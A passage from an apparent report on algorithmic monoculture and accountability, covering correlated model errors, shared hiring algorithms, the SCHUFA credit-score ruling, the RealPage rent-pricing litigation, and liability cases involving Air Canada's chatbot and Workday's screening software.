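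Buying from a different supplier may not help much either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of language models on whether statements were true, reading their judgements from internal activity instead of written answers. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the internal activity, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of each model mattered as much as the difference between them.

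### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Sharing a model can also hurt the organisations that adopt it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this in a theoretical setting where two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluators, who judge independently of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. For some level of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does, yet the two firms together hire weaker candidates than if both had kept their evaluators.

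The result requires two conditions. The first is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the runner-up on that list. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate, since the competitor is then more likely to pass over a good candidate.

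A committee with two posts to fill illustrates why independence helps. It could rank the candidates once and hire the top two, or it could hire the first, then rank the remaining candidates afresh the next day and hire the best of them. If the first ranking wrongly put a weak candidate second, the new one might correct the mistake. Two firms that share an algorithm use the same ranking, so they lose that chance to correct it.

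A small case with invented values shows the trap. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any employer. Under the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for every pair of candidates in the wrong order. Let that factor be 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. The evaluators then put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of each firm's hire is:

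| Choice | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their evaluators | 1.241 | 1.241 |
| Only Firm 1 adopts the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.227 |
| Both adopt the algorithm | 1.239 | 1.239 |

Firm 1 gains by adopting the algorithm. Firm 2 then does better by adopting it too, but both end up slightly worse off than when neither used it. The chance that the best candidate goes unhired also rises from 11.6% to 12.4%.

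The loss here is only about 0.2%. In another three-candidate example, Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate a loss of about 4%. With some other ranking models, sharing an algorithm does no harm, and an algorithm much better than the evaluators leaves both firms better off. The theorem therefore shows that the popularity of shared hiring software with employers is poor evidence that it improves hiring overall, but not that it makes real companies hire worse.

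### The objection to systemic exclusion

In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman objected to monoculture because of what it does to individuals. As Hedden and Raghavan present the argument, a rejection by one firm's algorithm matters less when the applicant can try another firm that uses a different one, and that option disappears when every firm uses the same algorithm. Creel and Hellman think this is wrong even if the people excluded do not share a race, sex or other social group. They propose making it illegal for one company or its algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending.

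Creel has since based the objection on contractualism, the theory that a system is unjust if the people it burdens could reasonably reject it. On this view, people shut out by a shared algorithm could reasonably reject it if a feasible and cheap alternative would reduce the exclusion without just shifting it to other people.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that the alternatives mostly just change who goes without a job. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without one however the firms rank them. The calculation about Maria counts rejections and assumes that each employer hires everyone its method approves. More people pass at least one method when the methods are independent, so the calculation implicitly adds jobs.

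In the example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C, and Firm 1 chooses first. Nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely.

- **One shared algorithm.** There are six possible rankings. C misses out in the two that put C last, so the chance is 2/6, or one third.
- **Two separate algorithms.** There are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C misses out in 12 of them, so the chance is again one third.

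Separate algorithms may not protect C, even though both are unlikely to rank C last. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, C, B and Firm 2 ranks them B, C, A, the firms hire A and B, and C misses out despite coming second on both lists.

Candidates who do well under a shared algorithm may also gain from it, because they get several offers and can take the one they like best. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, applicants who found a job were indeed happiest with it when all the firms used one model.

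### Where the reply holds

The reply works when the number of places is fixed and each person can take only one. Hedden and Raghavan apply it to jobs and college admissions, and roughly to lending, since lenders have limited money. In these settings, we should not expect breaking up a monoculture to reduce the number of people left without a job, a college place or a loan.

Different screening methods may leave different people without a flat, and those people may not deserve it. The equal chances of one third hold only if we know nothing about how the algorithms rank people. Ruth, the tenant with the dismissed eviction case, knows that the shared score counts the case against her. Her city has the same number of flats under any screening method, but the shared score puts her near the bottom of every landlord's list. Hedden and Raghavan accept a version of this point for groups. If every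 available algorithm ranks some group last, sharing one guarantees that a whole group misses out. They add that if no algorithm is that biased, sharing one prevents this outcome, while separate algorithms could still produce it by coincidence.

They also doubt that a shared algorithm would reject the same people year after year, because a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. That is true of a good algorithm, but pymetrics reused the same game results for 330 days, and new qualifications do not change an older applicant's date of birth. Some applicants, such as those behind on rent, also cannot afford to wait for a better algorithm.

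The reply fails for decisions without a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan's own example is film awards, since every jury could give its prize to the same actor. They leave medicine and criminal justice for later work. The same reasoning covers many of the decisions described in earlier sections. An insurer that wrongly denies a patient a nursing facility, or an agency that wrongly refuses a disability benefit, does not give the place to another deserving person. If five clinics use one model that misses a cancer in 20% of patients who have it, a patient with that cancer who visits all five still has a 20% chance of hearing that nothing is wrong. A lender that approves everyone above a cut-off is closer to the clinics than to an employer with one vacancy.

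Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a monoculture may be easier to inspect. An investigator can trace an outcome to a single ranking when there is only one algorithm, whereas with many the outcome also depends on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first. The pymetrics study supports this argument. Its researchers could follow the same applicants across 156 employers only because one company held all the records. But pymetrics had agreed to share them, which few vendors do.

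Even with the records, an audit that only looks at combined results can miss the problem. Across all positions, the models recommended Black applicants at 90% of the rate for white applicants, above the 80% that US regulators use as a warning threshold. When the researchers checked each position separately, about one in ten fell below that threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin.

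### Varied models, ensembles and lotteries

Kim and colleagues' simulation suggests that having organisations use different models would help, but later evidence suggests that using different suppliers is not enough. Bone and colleagues recommend that employers do part of the post-training with their own data, and that regulators measure how much different firms' decisions overlap. The measurement seems more urgent, since models from several suppliers could satisfy a rule requiring more than one supplier and still reject the same people.

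Another option is to combine many models into one, called an ensemble. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, 1,000 candidates applied to firms that each had its own imperfect estimate of every candidate. The firms made better hires when they all used the average of these estimates than when each used its own, and they did worst when they all shared an ordinary algorithm.

The simulations assumed that the firms' errors were independent, but language models' errors are not. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer and could outvote those that were right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) finds the same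 pattern in multiple-choice tests of 67 models. At least one model was almost always right, so the difficulty was knowing which to believe on a given question.

An ensemble of models also leaves authority concentrated, because whoever maintains it sets the rule for every employer that uses it. The ensemble may make fewer mistakes than any single model in it, but when it misjudges an applicant, all of those employers still make the same mistake.

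Creel prefers randomisation. Suppose five employers share a model, and each has a person read a random tenth of the applications that the model rejects. Someone the model wrongly rejects at all five would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of having a person read at least one of their applications, instead of no chance. An employer with 1,000 rejections would have to read 100 extra applications. It would also learn something about the people its model turns away, which it otherwise never does. Hedden and Raghavan regard this failure to explore as perhaps the best objection to monoculture. They prove, in a simple model of people choosing between two options, that a population is more likely to settle on the worse option if it shares all its information than if it is split into several groups that learn separately.

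Whether it is fair to decide by lottery depends on what people are owed. The philosopher John Broome thinks that people with unequal claims to something should get unequal chances of receiving it. Hedden and Raghavan suspect that fairness may simply require giving it to those with the strongest claims. A lottery among similar job candidates seems defensible, because scores near the cut-off are unreliable. A lottery would be a bad way to allocate a benefit to which the law entitles everyone who qualifies.

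Algorithmic pluralism, which Jain and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims to ensure that no set of algorithms severely limits people's access to opportunities. For example, an employer might accept a work trial instead of a test score, so that someone who does badly on the test has another way in. Variety among models is not enough, because ten different models that all read the same CV would not give applicants this alternative.

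A drawback of pluralism is that it favours people with the time and money to keep applying. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, when firms ranked people independently, applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to find a job as those who sent one. When all the firms shared a model, they were only about twice as likely. Free applications and common forms would reduce this advantage, but applicants would still need time to prepare for ten different tests.

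### Second opinions and shared corrections

A shared model weakens exit, in Hirschman's sense, without any employer refusing to let people leave. It also weakens a common way of contesting a decision, which is to get a second opinion and use it as evidence that the first was wrong. If two models have the same error rate p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use for joint errors implies:

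chance that the second is wrong, given that the first is wrong = p + ρ × (1 − p)

If two models each err in 20% of cases and their errors are independent, a second opinion corrects 80% of the first model's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.26, it corrects 59%, and at 0.36 only 51%. A second opinion from the same model corrects none. The correlations come from judgements about factual statements, so the figures only illustrate the effect. But an organisation that has one language model check another's refusals should not treat their agreement as an independent review.

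People turned down by two organisations may not know that the same model assessed them both times. Pymetrics used 42 of its models for more than one employer, and an applicant to two employers that shared a model would have received the same score twice. Each further refusal looks like independent confirmation that the applicant is unsuitable, which gives them less reason to object. A notice naming the vendor and the model, as Colorado will require on request from 2027, would let applicants see that both employers used the same model.

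One successful challenge can do much more when employers share a model. An applicant harmed by five employers' separate mistakes has to challenge each one successfully, but if the mistake is in a shared model, one correction by the vendor fixes it for every employer, including for applicants who never complained. A faulty update also reaches every employer at once.

This advantage depends on the challenge reaching someone who can change the model. An employer that loses a complaint can hire the applicant, or stop using the software, without the vendor changing anything. The Houston judge's remedy for secret teacher scores was for the school district to end its policy, which would have left SAS free to sell the same scores elsewhere. The litigation against the software company Workday, covered in a later section, concerns whether applicants can take their case to the vendor. Vendors of credit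 scores, the subject of the next section, are in a similar position.

Correcting a model leaves old refusals in place, but a vendor that has stored applications can find the people it wrongly turned away. For the hiring study, pymetrics ran 939 people through 495 models, producing more than 460,000 results. After fixing a mistake, a vendor could rerun its past applicants in the same way and send each employer a list of applicants whose results changed. Many of the jobs would be gone, but the employers could invite those people to apply again.

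## When scores and prices decide across a market

An applicant turned down through shared hiring software can at least name the employer that refused. Credit scores and rents are harder to trace to anyone's decision. A bank refuses a loan because the applicant's score is too low, but the bank did not calculate the score. A landlord raises the rent to "the market rate", but software calculated that rate from thousands of other leases.

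Buyers have always faced prices that no single person chose, and a long tradition in economics regards this as a main advantage of markets.

### Hayek's defence of prices

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) argued that no central body could coordinate an economy as well as prices do, because it could never gather the knowledge it would need. Much of that knowledge is about particular places and moments. A shipper knows which vessels are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone next week. Official statistics omit such details because their compilers have to group together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot.

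Those people still need to know how their choices fit with everyone else's, and they can learn this from prices. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of firms use less or switch to something else. Few of them know which event happened, and knowing wouldn't change what they should do.

On this view, the lack of an explanation is not a defect, because sellers do not have the information they would need to justify every price. Competition also lets buyers leave instead of appealing, so in Hirschman's terms, exit makes voice unnecessary. If a landlord charges too much, tenants go elsewhere, the flats stand empty and the landlord has to lower the rent.

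Hayek wrote "The Use of Knowledge in Society" in answer to Oskar Lange, who defended a form of market socialism, so the essay compares markets with central planning, not with markets in which buyers have more rights. It defines competition as planning by many separate people, and places monopoly, where an organised industry does the planning, halfway between competition and central planning. Its defence of markets is therefore much weaker when sellers no longer decide separately.

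### What leaving requires

Exit protects a buyer under four conditions. She must have alternatives, the sellers must judge independently of one another, she must be able to afford to switch, and she must know that she is getting a bad deal. For a tenant, most of this fits into one line:

gain from moving = (rent here − rent elsewhere) × months in the new flat − cost of moving

Suppose Lena pays $2,000 a month for a flat that would cost $1,940 if landlords competed, and moving would cost her $1,500. If another landlord charges $1,940, she saves $60 a month and recovers the cost of moving after 25 months. If the other landlord uses the same pricing software and charges $1,990, she saves $10 a month and recovers the cost after 150 months, or twelve and a half years.

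A landlord can therefore overcharge Lena a little without losing her, and can overcharge her more if neighbouring landlords do the same. She may also never find out, because if advertised rents are all too high, hers will look normal by comparison. A borrower refused by several banks that consult the same score has a similar problem.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies lenders with credit scores. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes that each person will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase entries she thought were wrong.

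SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018, lost, and went to court.

The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Article 22 of the GDPR covered the score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court applied the article's three conditions:

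1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble uses it broadly. The Court thought it could include the calculation of a person's probability of repaying.
2. **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** The question concerned a score that software had calculated from personal data, so this was not in dispute.
3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

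The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask the bank how SCHUFA had calculated her score, but the bank generally would not know. SCHUFA would know but could answer that it had made no decision. Companies could then escape Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The Court therefore held that producing the score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

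Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling makes the scoring company answerable as well as the bank. The company needs one of the grounds on which Article 22 allows automated decisions, and the person scored can contest the score with the company. She can also ask the company about the logic it used, a right that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* later made more specific. Ruth's landlords and their scoring company could each send her to the other, but the same reasoning should prevent that if they were in the EU and the landlords refused nearly everyone below the cut-off.

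The ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Suppose two banks buy the same score. One refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below 600, while the other asks all such applicants for payslips and lends to 40 of every 100. The score counts as a decision about the first bank's applicants but perhaps not about the second's. The scoring company's duties then depend on how its customers use the score, which an applicant cannot see.

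An applicant who wins against the scoring company may get a corrected score, but a bank still has to reconsider the loan application. OQ waited more than five years after her complaint for the Court's ruling, which interpreted the law but left the German court to decide her case.

### How RealPage's software priced flats

The Texas company RealPage sells software that recommends rents. The company estimates that it has at least 80% of the US market for such software among large landlords. The Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) contains the government's detailed allegations about how the software worked. The case against RealPage settled before a court ruled on them.

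Landlords who used RealPage's two main products, AIRM and YieldStar, gave it data every night. The data included the rents tenants had actually agreed to pay after discounts, lease renewals, applications and expected vacancies. The two products priced about 3 million units, but RealPage also collected data through its other software, which covered more than 16 million. The recommendation for a one-bedroom flat then took several steps:

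1. The software picked similar buildings nearby and worked out the lowest and highest rents among them.
2. It forecast how many flats the landlord would let and compared this with actual lettings.
3. It used competitors' leases to estimate how many tenants a higher rent would drive away.
4. It recommended a rent. This could rise because competitors' rents had risen, even if the building had no shortage of flats.

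The software never recommended a rent below the lowest in step 1, but it could go above the highest. When a building had too little history of its own, the software used data from a similar building. If it used the same sources for two competing buildings, their recommended rents would become increasingly similar.

Each morning, a property manager could accept the software's recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent or choose another. The manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to give a business reason for each one they did not accept. If RealPage's pricing adviser disagreed, the matter went to the manager's superior. Landlords could also let the software accept its own recommendations within set limits. For example, if the software recommended a 5% increase and the daily limit was 4%, it could automatically raise the rent by 4%.

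This procedure left some room for Hayek's person on the spot, since a manager could object that the software lacked data on a building site next door. But preferring a different price was not a sufficient reason, so a manager who only wanted to undercut the building across the street would have had trouble. The lower limit also tied rents to competitors' rents, even when a flat was not finding a tenant. Hayek noted that prices convey information less well as they become more rigid.

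### How much the recommendations mattered

Landlords do not have to follow RealPage's suggestions (Rico, 2025). Between January 2017 and June 2023, they set new rents within 1% of the recommendation in 40–50% of cases. The government stressed that nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation and more than 85% were within 5%.

The wider ranges are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose yesterday's rent was $2,000 and the software recommends $2,030. A manager who rejects the increase and keeps the old rent is still within 1.5% of the recommendation. On the other hand, the acceptance rate leaves out some of the software's influence, because even after a manager had overridden the general recommendation, the software used competitors' data again to set the rent for each flat and lease length.

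RealPage told prospective clients that its products let them outperform competitors by 2–7%. That figure does not measure how much tenants overpaid, because better forecasts might raise income by filling flats faster, and landlords cannot all outperform one another.

The complaint gives reasons to doubt that tenants could protect themselves by leaving. In 595 postcode areas with at least 1,000 flats each, five or fewer landlords managed more than half of them. People need somewhere to live, so higher rents reduce demand relatively little. Landlords do not publish the rents they offer existing tenants, so RealPage could compare renewal rents across a city but tenants could not.

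The most disputed condition was independence. Renters often compare several buildings, and the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) argues that landlords compete harder for them when they cannot see each other's private data. The complaint also alleges that landlords shared information directly. Camden, a large landlord, allegedly asked its competitor Greystar what increases it was getting on renewals, and Greystar told it. If so, some of the coordination happened without the software, which makes it harder to tell how much the software itself raised rents.

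### How the RealPage cases ended

The federal government and several states sued RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, in August 2024 and added six landlords to the suit in January 2025. They alleged that the landlords had illegally shared private data and agreed to align their pricing by using the software as RealPage had designed it. They also accused RealPage of illegally monopolising the market for such software, where its access to landlords' data made it hard for others to compete.

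RealPage and the federal government settled in November 2025, and a judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage paid the government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the main changes:

- The software may generally not use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent.
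- RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a current lease.
- Limits on increases and decreases must be symmetrical, and each landlord must set its own.
- RealPage may not obstruct a landlord who rejects a recommendation.

RealPage can still sell the same software to competing landlords, as long as it uses permitted data. Common Dreams quotes a critic who objected that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". That is true if landlords agree to follow a common price, whatever data produced it. But prices could also be similar without an agreement, because landlords read the same advertisements or because a shared model makes the same mistake everywhere.

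Two states passed laws restricting pricing algorithms in October 2025. New York barred landlords from setting rents with software that collects data from several owners and recommends rents to them, whether or not the data is confidential. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers every industry. It forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing another business into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends.

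Tenants got money from a separate class action. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the first suits date from late 2022 and that the court has approved settlements of nearly $360 million. The class includes people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025 in buildings licensed to use the software, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing. If one person claimed for each of the 3 million units that AIRM and YieldStar priced, each would get about $120 before legal costs. The actual amount depends on how many people claim.

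Some states are still suing RealPage. North Carolina's attorney general confirmed to WSOC-TV that the state's case was continuing after the federal deal. RealPage has argued that the deal leaves the states with nothing to sue over. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states have asked the court to reject that argument.

### Why nobody hears a complaint about a price

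George Eldridge was entitled to a hearing because the government had stopped benefits he was already receiving. Lena has no such entitlement to a flat at $1,940. The landlord is offering her a contract, and her legal options are generally to accept it or look elsewhere. A borrower whose bank charges a high rate is usually in the same position.

Data protection law would not help Lena much even in Europe. OQ could ask about a score because SCHUFA had calculated it from data about her. RealPage's software prices a flat before anyone applies for it, so there is no mistake about Lena to correct. If a landlord used Lena's personal data to set her rent, she would have a better case.

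Competition law can deal with rents because the legal question is whether competing landlords decided separately, not whether $2,000 is fair. A landlord who arrived at the same rent independently would usually have done nothing wrong. Competition law would do little for OQ, since many banks can each choose to buy SCHUFA's scores without agreeing on anything.

The remedies also differ. OQ can seek an explanation and a new look at her score, which leaves the scoring method in place for everyone else. A competition case can change how software prices millions of flats, but no one reconsiders Lena's rent. She may receive a payment years later, perhaps after the rent has forced her to move out.

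### The cost of justifying every price

One could try to close this gap by requiring landlords to justify a rent to anyone who asked, but this could be very expensive. Willow Bridge, one of the landlords in the federal case, manages more than 240,000 units. If 5% were vacant and it spent ten minutes a day justifying the rent of each, this would take 2,000 hours a day, or 250 full-time employees. Tenants would probably pay for much of this through their rents.

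A duty to justify prices could also make them worse. A landlord who had to defend every change might not lower the rent in a bad month, for fear of having to justify raising it again. The easiest defence would be that other landlords charge the same, which would give landlords a reason to collect data on each other's rents, a practice that competition law is meant to prevent.

These are good reasons not to hold a hearing over every rent, but they do not apply to checking the method that produces the rents. Willow Bridge's proposed settlement would let the government inspect the code of the landlord's own pricing software, and one inspection can cover every flat the software prices. RealPage also found it practical to demand reasons for individual prices when managers wanted to depart from its recommendations, although writing a short note to an adviser takes far less work than a hearing.

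The objection is weaker for credit scores. A bank does not refuse the same person every day, and the score is based on information that the person may be able to correct. The scoring company already holds the file and has to review it only when someone complains.

### Who held the four powers

| Power | Credit scores after the SCHUFA ruling | Rents under RealPage's original system |
|---|---|---|
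| Set the rule | The scoring company designs the score, and each lender chooses its cut-off | RealPage designed the model, and landlords chose some settings |
| Apply it | The company calculates the score, and the lender grants or refuses the loan | The software recommended a rent, and the landlord accepted or changed it |
| Review the result | The company, if lenders draw strongly on the score, then the data protection authority and the courts | RealPage's advisers and the landlord's managers, but nobody at a tenant's request |
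| Change the rule | The scoring company for the score, each lender for its cut-off | RealPage, until the government and tenants sued |

RealPage's system included a daily review, but only of managers who wanted to depart from its recommendations. The federal settlement adds an outside monitor to check whether RealPage obeys the court's judgment, but the monitor does not hear tenants' complaints about their rents. The monitor's term is three years, and the government can extend it by up to 18 months.

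## Who answers for a decision made by many parties

OQ's bank and SCHUFA could each say the other was responsible for refusing her, until the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be a decision. Hiring software can involve more companies, each with a smaller part in the result. If each can blame another, a rejected applicant faces an accountability gap. But people use that phrase for several problems that need different remedies.

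### Five parties to one rejection

Suppose Irene, who is 52, applies to an insurance company for a job handling claims. She has done this work for 20 years, apart from 14 months of cancer treatment. Screening software rates her application "low", and the next morning she gets a rejection email. Five parties contributed to the rejection. The last column of the table outlines their position under US law.

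| Party | What it controls | What it knows | What it can be made to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier, which sold career histories for training | Which details the histories include | That many people have gaps in their careers, but not why | Breach of its contract with the vendor |
| Model provider, whose language model reads CVs | The general model and its terms of use | How the model does on standard tests, but nothing about this job | Little under employment law, unless it took part in the screening |
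| Vendor, which trained the model to rate applicants | What the ratings reward | How the ratings work across all its customers | Discrimination, if a court treats it as the employer's agent |
| Employer, the deployer | Whether to use the ratings, and how | The job and the people it hired, but not why Irene rated low | Discrimination in its hiring, whoever supplied the software |
| Recruiter | Whether to open Irene's application | Her rating, and her CV if they open it | Their own work, to a manager |

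The recruiter had two hours for 400 applications, or 18 seconds each. They read the 40 that the software rated highest and rejected the rest in one batch. Nobody had programmed the software to penalise illness, but the vendor had trained it on past hiring decisions, in which employers interviewed fewer people with long career gaps.

Any of the five could have prevented Irene's rejection, but she knows only the employer's name. The supplier could have warned that many CV gaps reflect illness or childcare, and the model provider could have required testing before anyone used its model for hiring. The vendor could have compared the ratings of CVs that were identical except for a gap. The employer could have had someone read a sample of the low-rated applications, and the recruiter could have opened hers.

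### Four problems called an accountability gap

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson wanted to hold individual officials responsible for their own contributions, rather than blame only the person at the top or everyone collectively. In a 1996 article, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software and added three other obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it.

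Each of the five parties to Irene's rejection can say that its contribution was small and would have done no harm without the others. This problem has little to do with AI, since five clerks handling a paper file in turn could produce the same result. The remedy is to make someone responsible for the outcome as well as for their own part of the work.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias's *responsibility gap*, from a 2004 article, does depend on the technology. The argument has three steps:

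1. People are responsible only for what they can foresee and control.
2. A machine that learns can follow rules that its makers did not write and cannot predict.
3. Some of its actions are therefore ones for which neither the maker nor the operator is responsible, and the machine cannot be responsible either.

Irene's vendor could have discovered the penalty for career gaps in an afternoon by running 1,000 CVs through the model twice, once with a 14-month gap and once without. Matthias's argument therefore does not excuse the vendor for that penalty, even though the vendor did not choose it and could not have listed in advance everyone the model would rate low. The argument may excuse the vendor for a freak result that no reasonable test would reveal.

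In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, used the term *moral crumple zone* to describe how blame can fall on the wrong person. The human operator nearest the harm absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One example in the article is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which many accounts blamed on operator error. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it.

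The insurer could truthfully tell Irene that a recruiter was supposed to read her application and did not. It might then discipline the recruiter. The recruiter would have answered for the decision despite having only 18 seconds per file, and the next applicant with a career gap would get the same rating. Italy's rule that the official is solely responsible for an AI-supported decision carries this risk wherever officials lack the time to check.

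An organisation can also create a gap on purpose. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham (2019) call it *agency laundering* when someone obscures their own responsibility by attributing a decision to a technology. Suppose the insurer's managers want younger staff but know they can't say so. They buy the software, notice that it recommends few people over 50 and never ask why. The patients suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict make a related accusation, which the company denies. Clearer job descriptions would not solve this, because the managers benefit from the confusion. An investigator would have to find out what the managers could easily have learned but chose not to.

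### Air Canada's chatbot

After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied later, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer included a link to a page that stated the policy correctly.

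British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to think one part of it was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

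The ruling does not bind other courts, and the case was easy for two reasons. Air Canada controlled the website, the fare policy and the refund, so the tribunal did not have to consider any outside supplier. Moffatt had also kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Irene's employer, by contrast, can point to four other parties, and she has no record of how the software rated her.

### The theory that made a vendor answerable

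Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday is closer to Irene's situation. Many employers use Workday's software to collect and screen applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

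Workday replied that it was a software vendor, and that the laws he relied on cover employers and employment agencies. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin considered three ways to bring a vendor under those laws:

- **Employment agency.** Lin rejected this theory because an agency finds candidates for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself.
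- **Agent of the employers.** Lin accepted this as plausible. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday their traditional task of rejecting applicants.
- **Indirect employer.** Lin did not need to decide this.

Under the agent theory, whether a company is an employer's agent depends on the task the employer delegated, whether software or a person performs it. A company that sells spreadsheets is not an agent if an employer uses one to reject every applicant over 40, because the employer has not delegated any part of the hiring decision.

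At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor whose tool secretly rejects graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without agent liability, nobody would seem to be liable for it, and Lin wrote that the theory was meant to close this gap.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Mobley could continue with claims of disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. These claims avoid much of Matthias's problem because the plaintiff does not have to show that anyone intended the result, though the defendant can still try to justify the practice.

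In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using this theory in their enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private lawsuits such as Mobley's therefore matter more.

State law may reach vendors more directly. In June 2026, Lin let claims under California's discrimination law proceed against Workday for its own conduct at its California headquarters, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. These claims do not depend on whether Workday's customers are liable, and the applicants can live in other states. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor, also alleges under federal disability law that hiring software screens people out for signs of illness such as medical leave, much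 as Irene's did. Workday denies discriminating and says its technology looks only at job qualifications, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

### Who may join the Workday case

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) provisionally let other people join the age claim. They had to be 40 or over and to have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020. Workday's AI must also have denied them a recommendation, which means that:

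- the AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application;
- the result was not a recommendation to hire;
- the employer received that result, or the software rejected the application automatically.

Applicants whom the software rejected only on criteria the employer had chosen do not qualify. The order did not settle what counts as a recommendation. One of Workday's tools rates applicants from "strong" to "low", and the two sides still had to work out whether a "good" or "fair" rating counts as one.

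Members do not have to show that they would have got the job. They allege that they had to compete on unequal terms, and that injury is enough to ask for an order changing the software, though damages would require more. Workday said that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in this period. That figure counts applications rather than people, and it includes applications to employers that never turned on the AI features.

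The deadline for joining the lawsuit was 7 March 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. More than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to split up this group, so that each member would have to sue alone, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for larger classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each employer configures the software and decides whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000.

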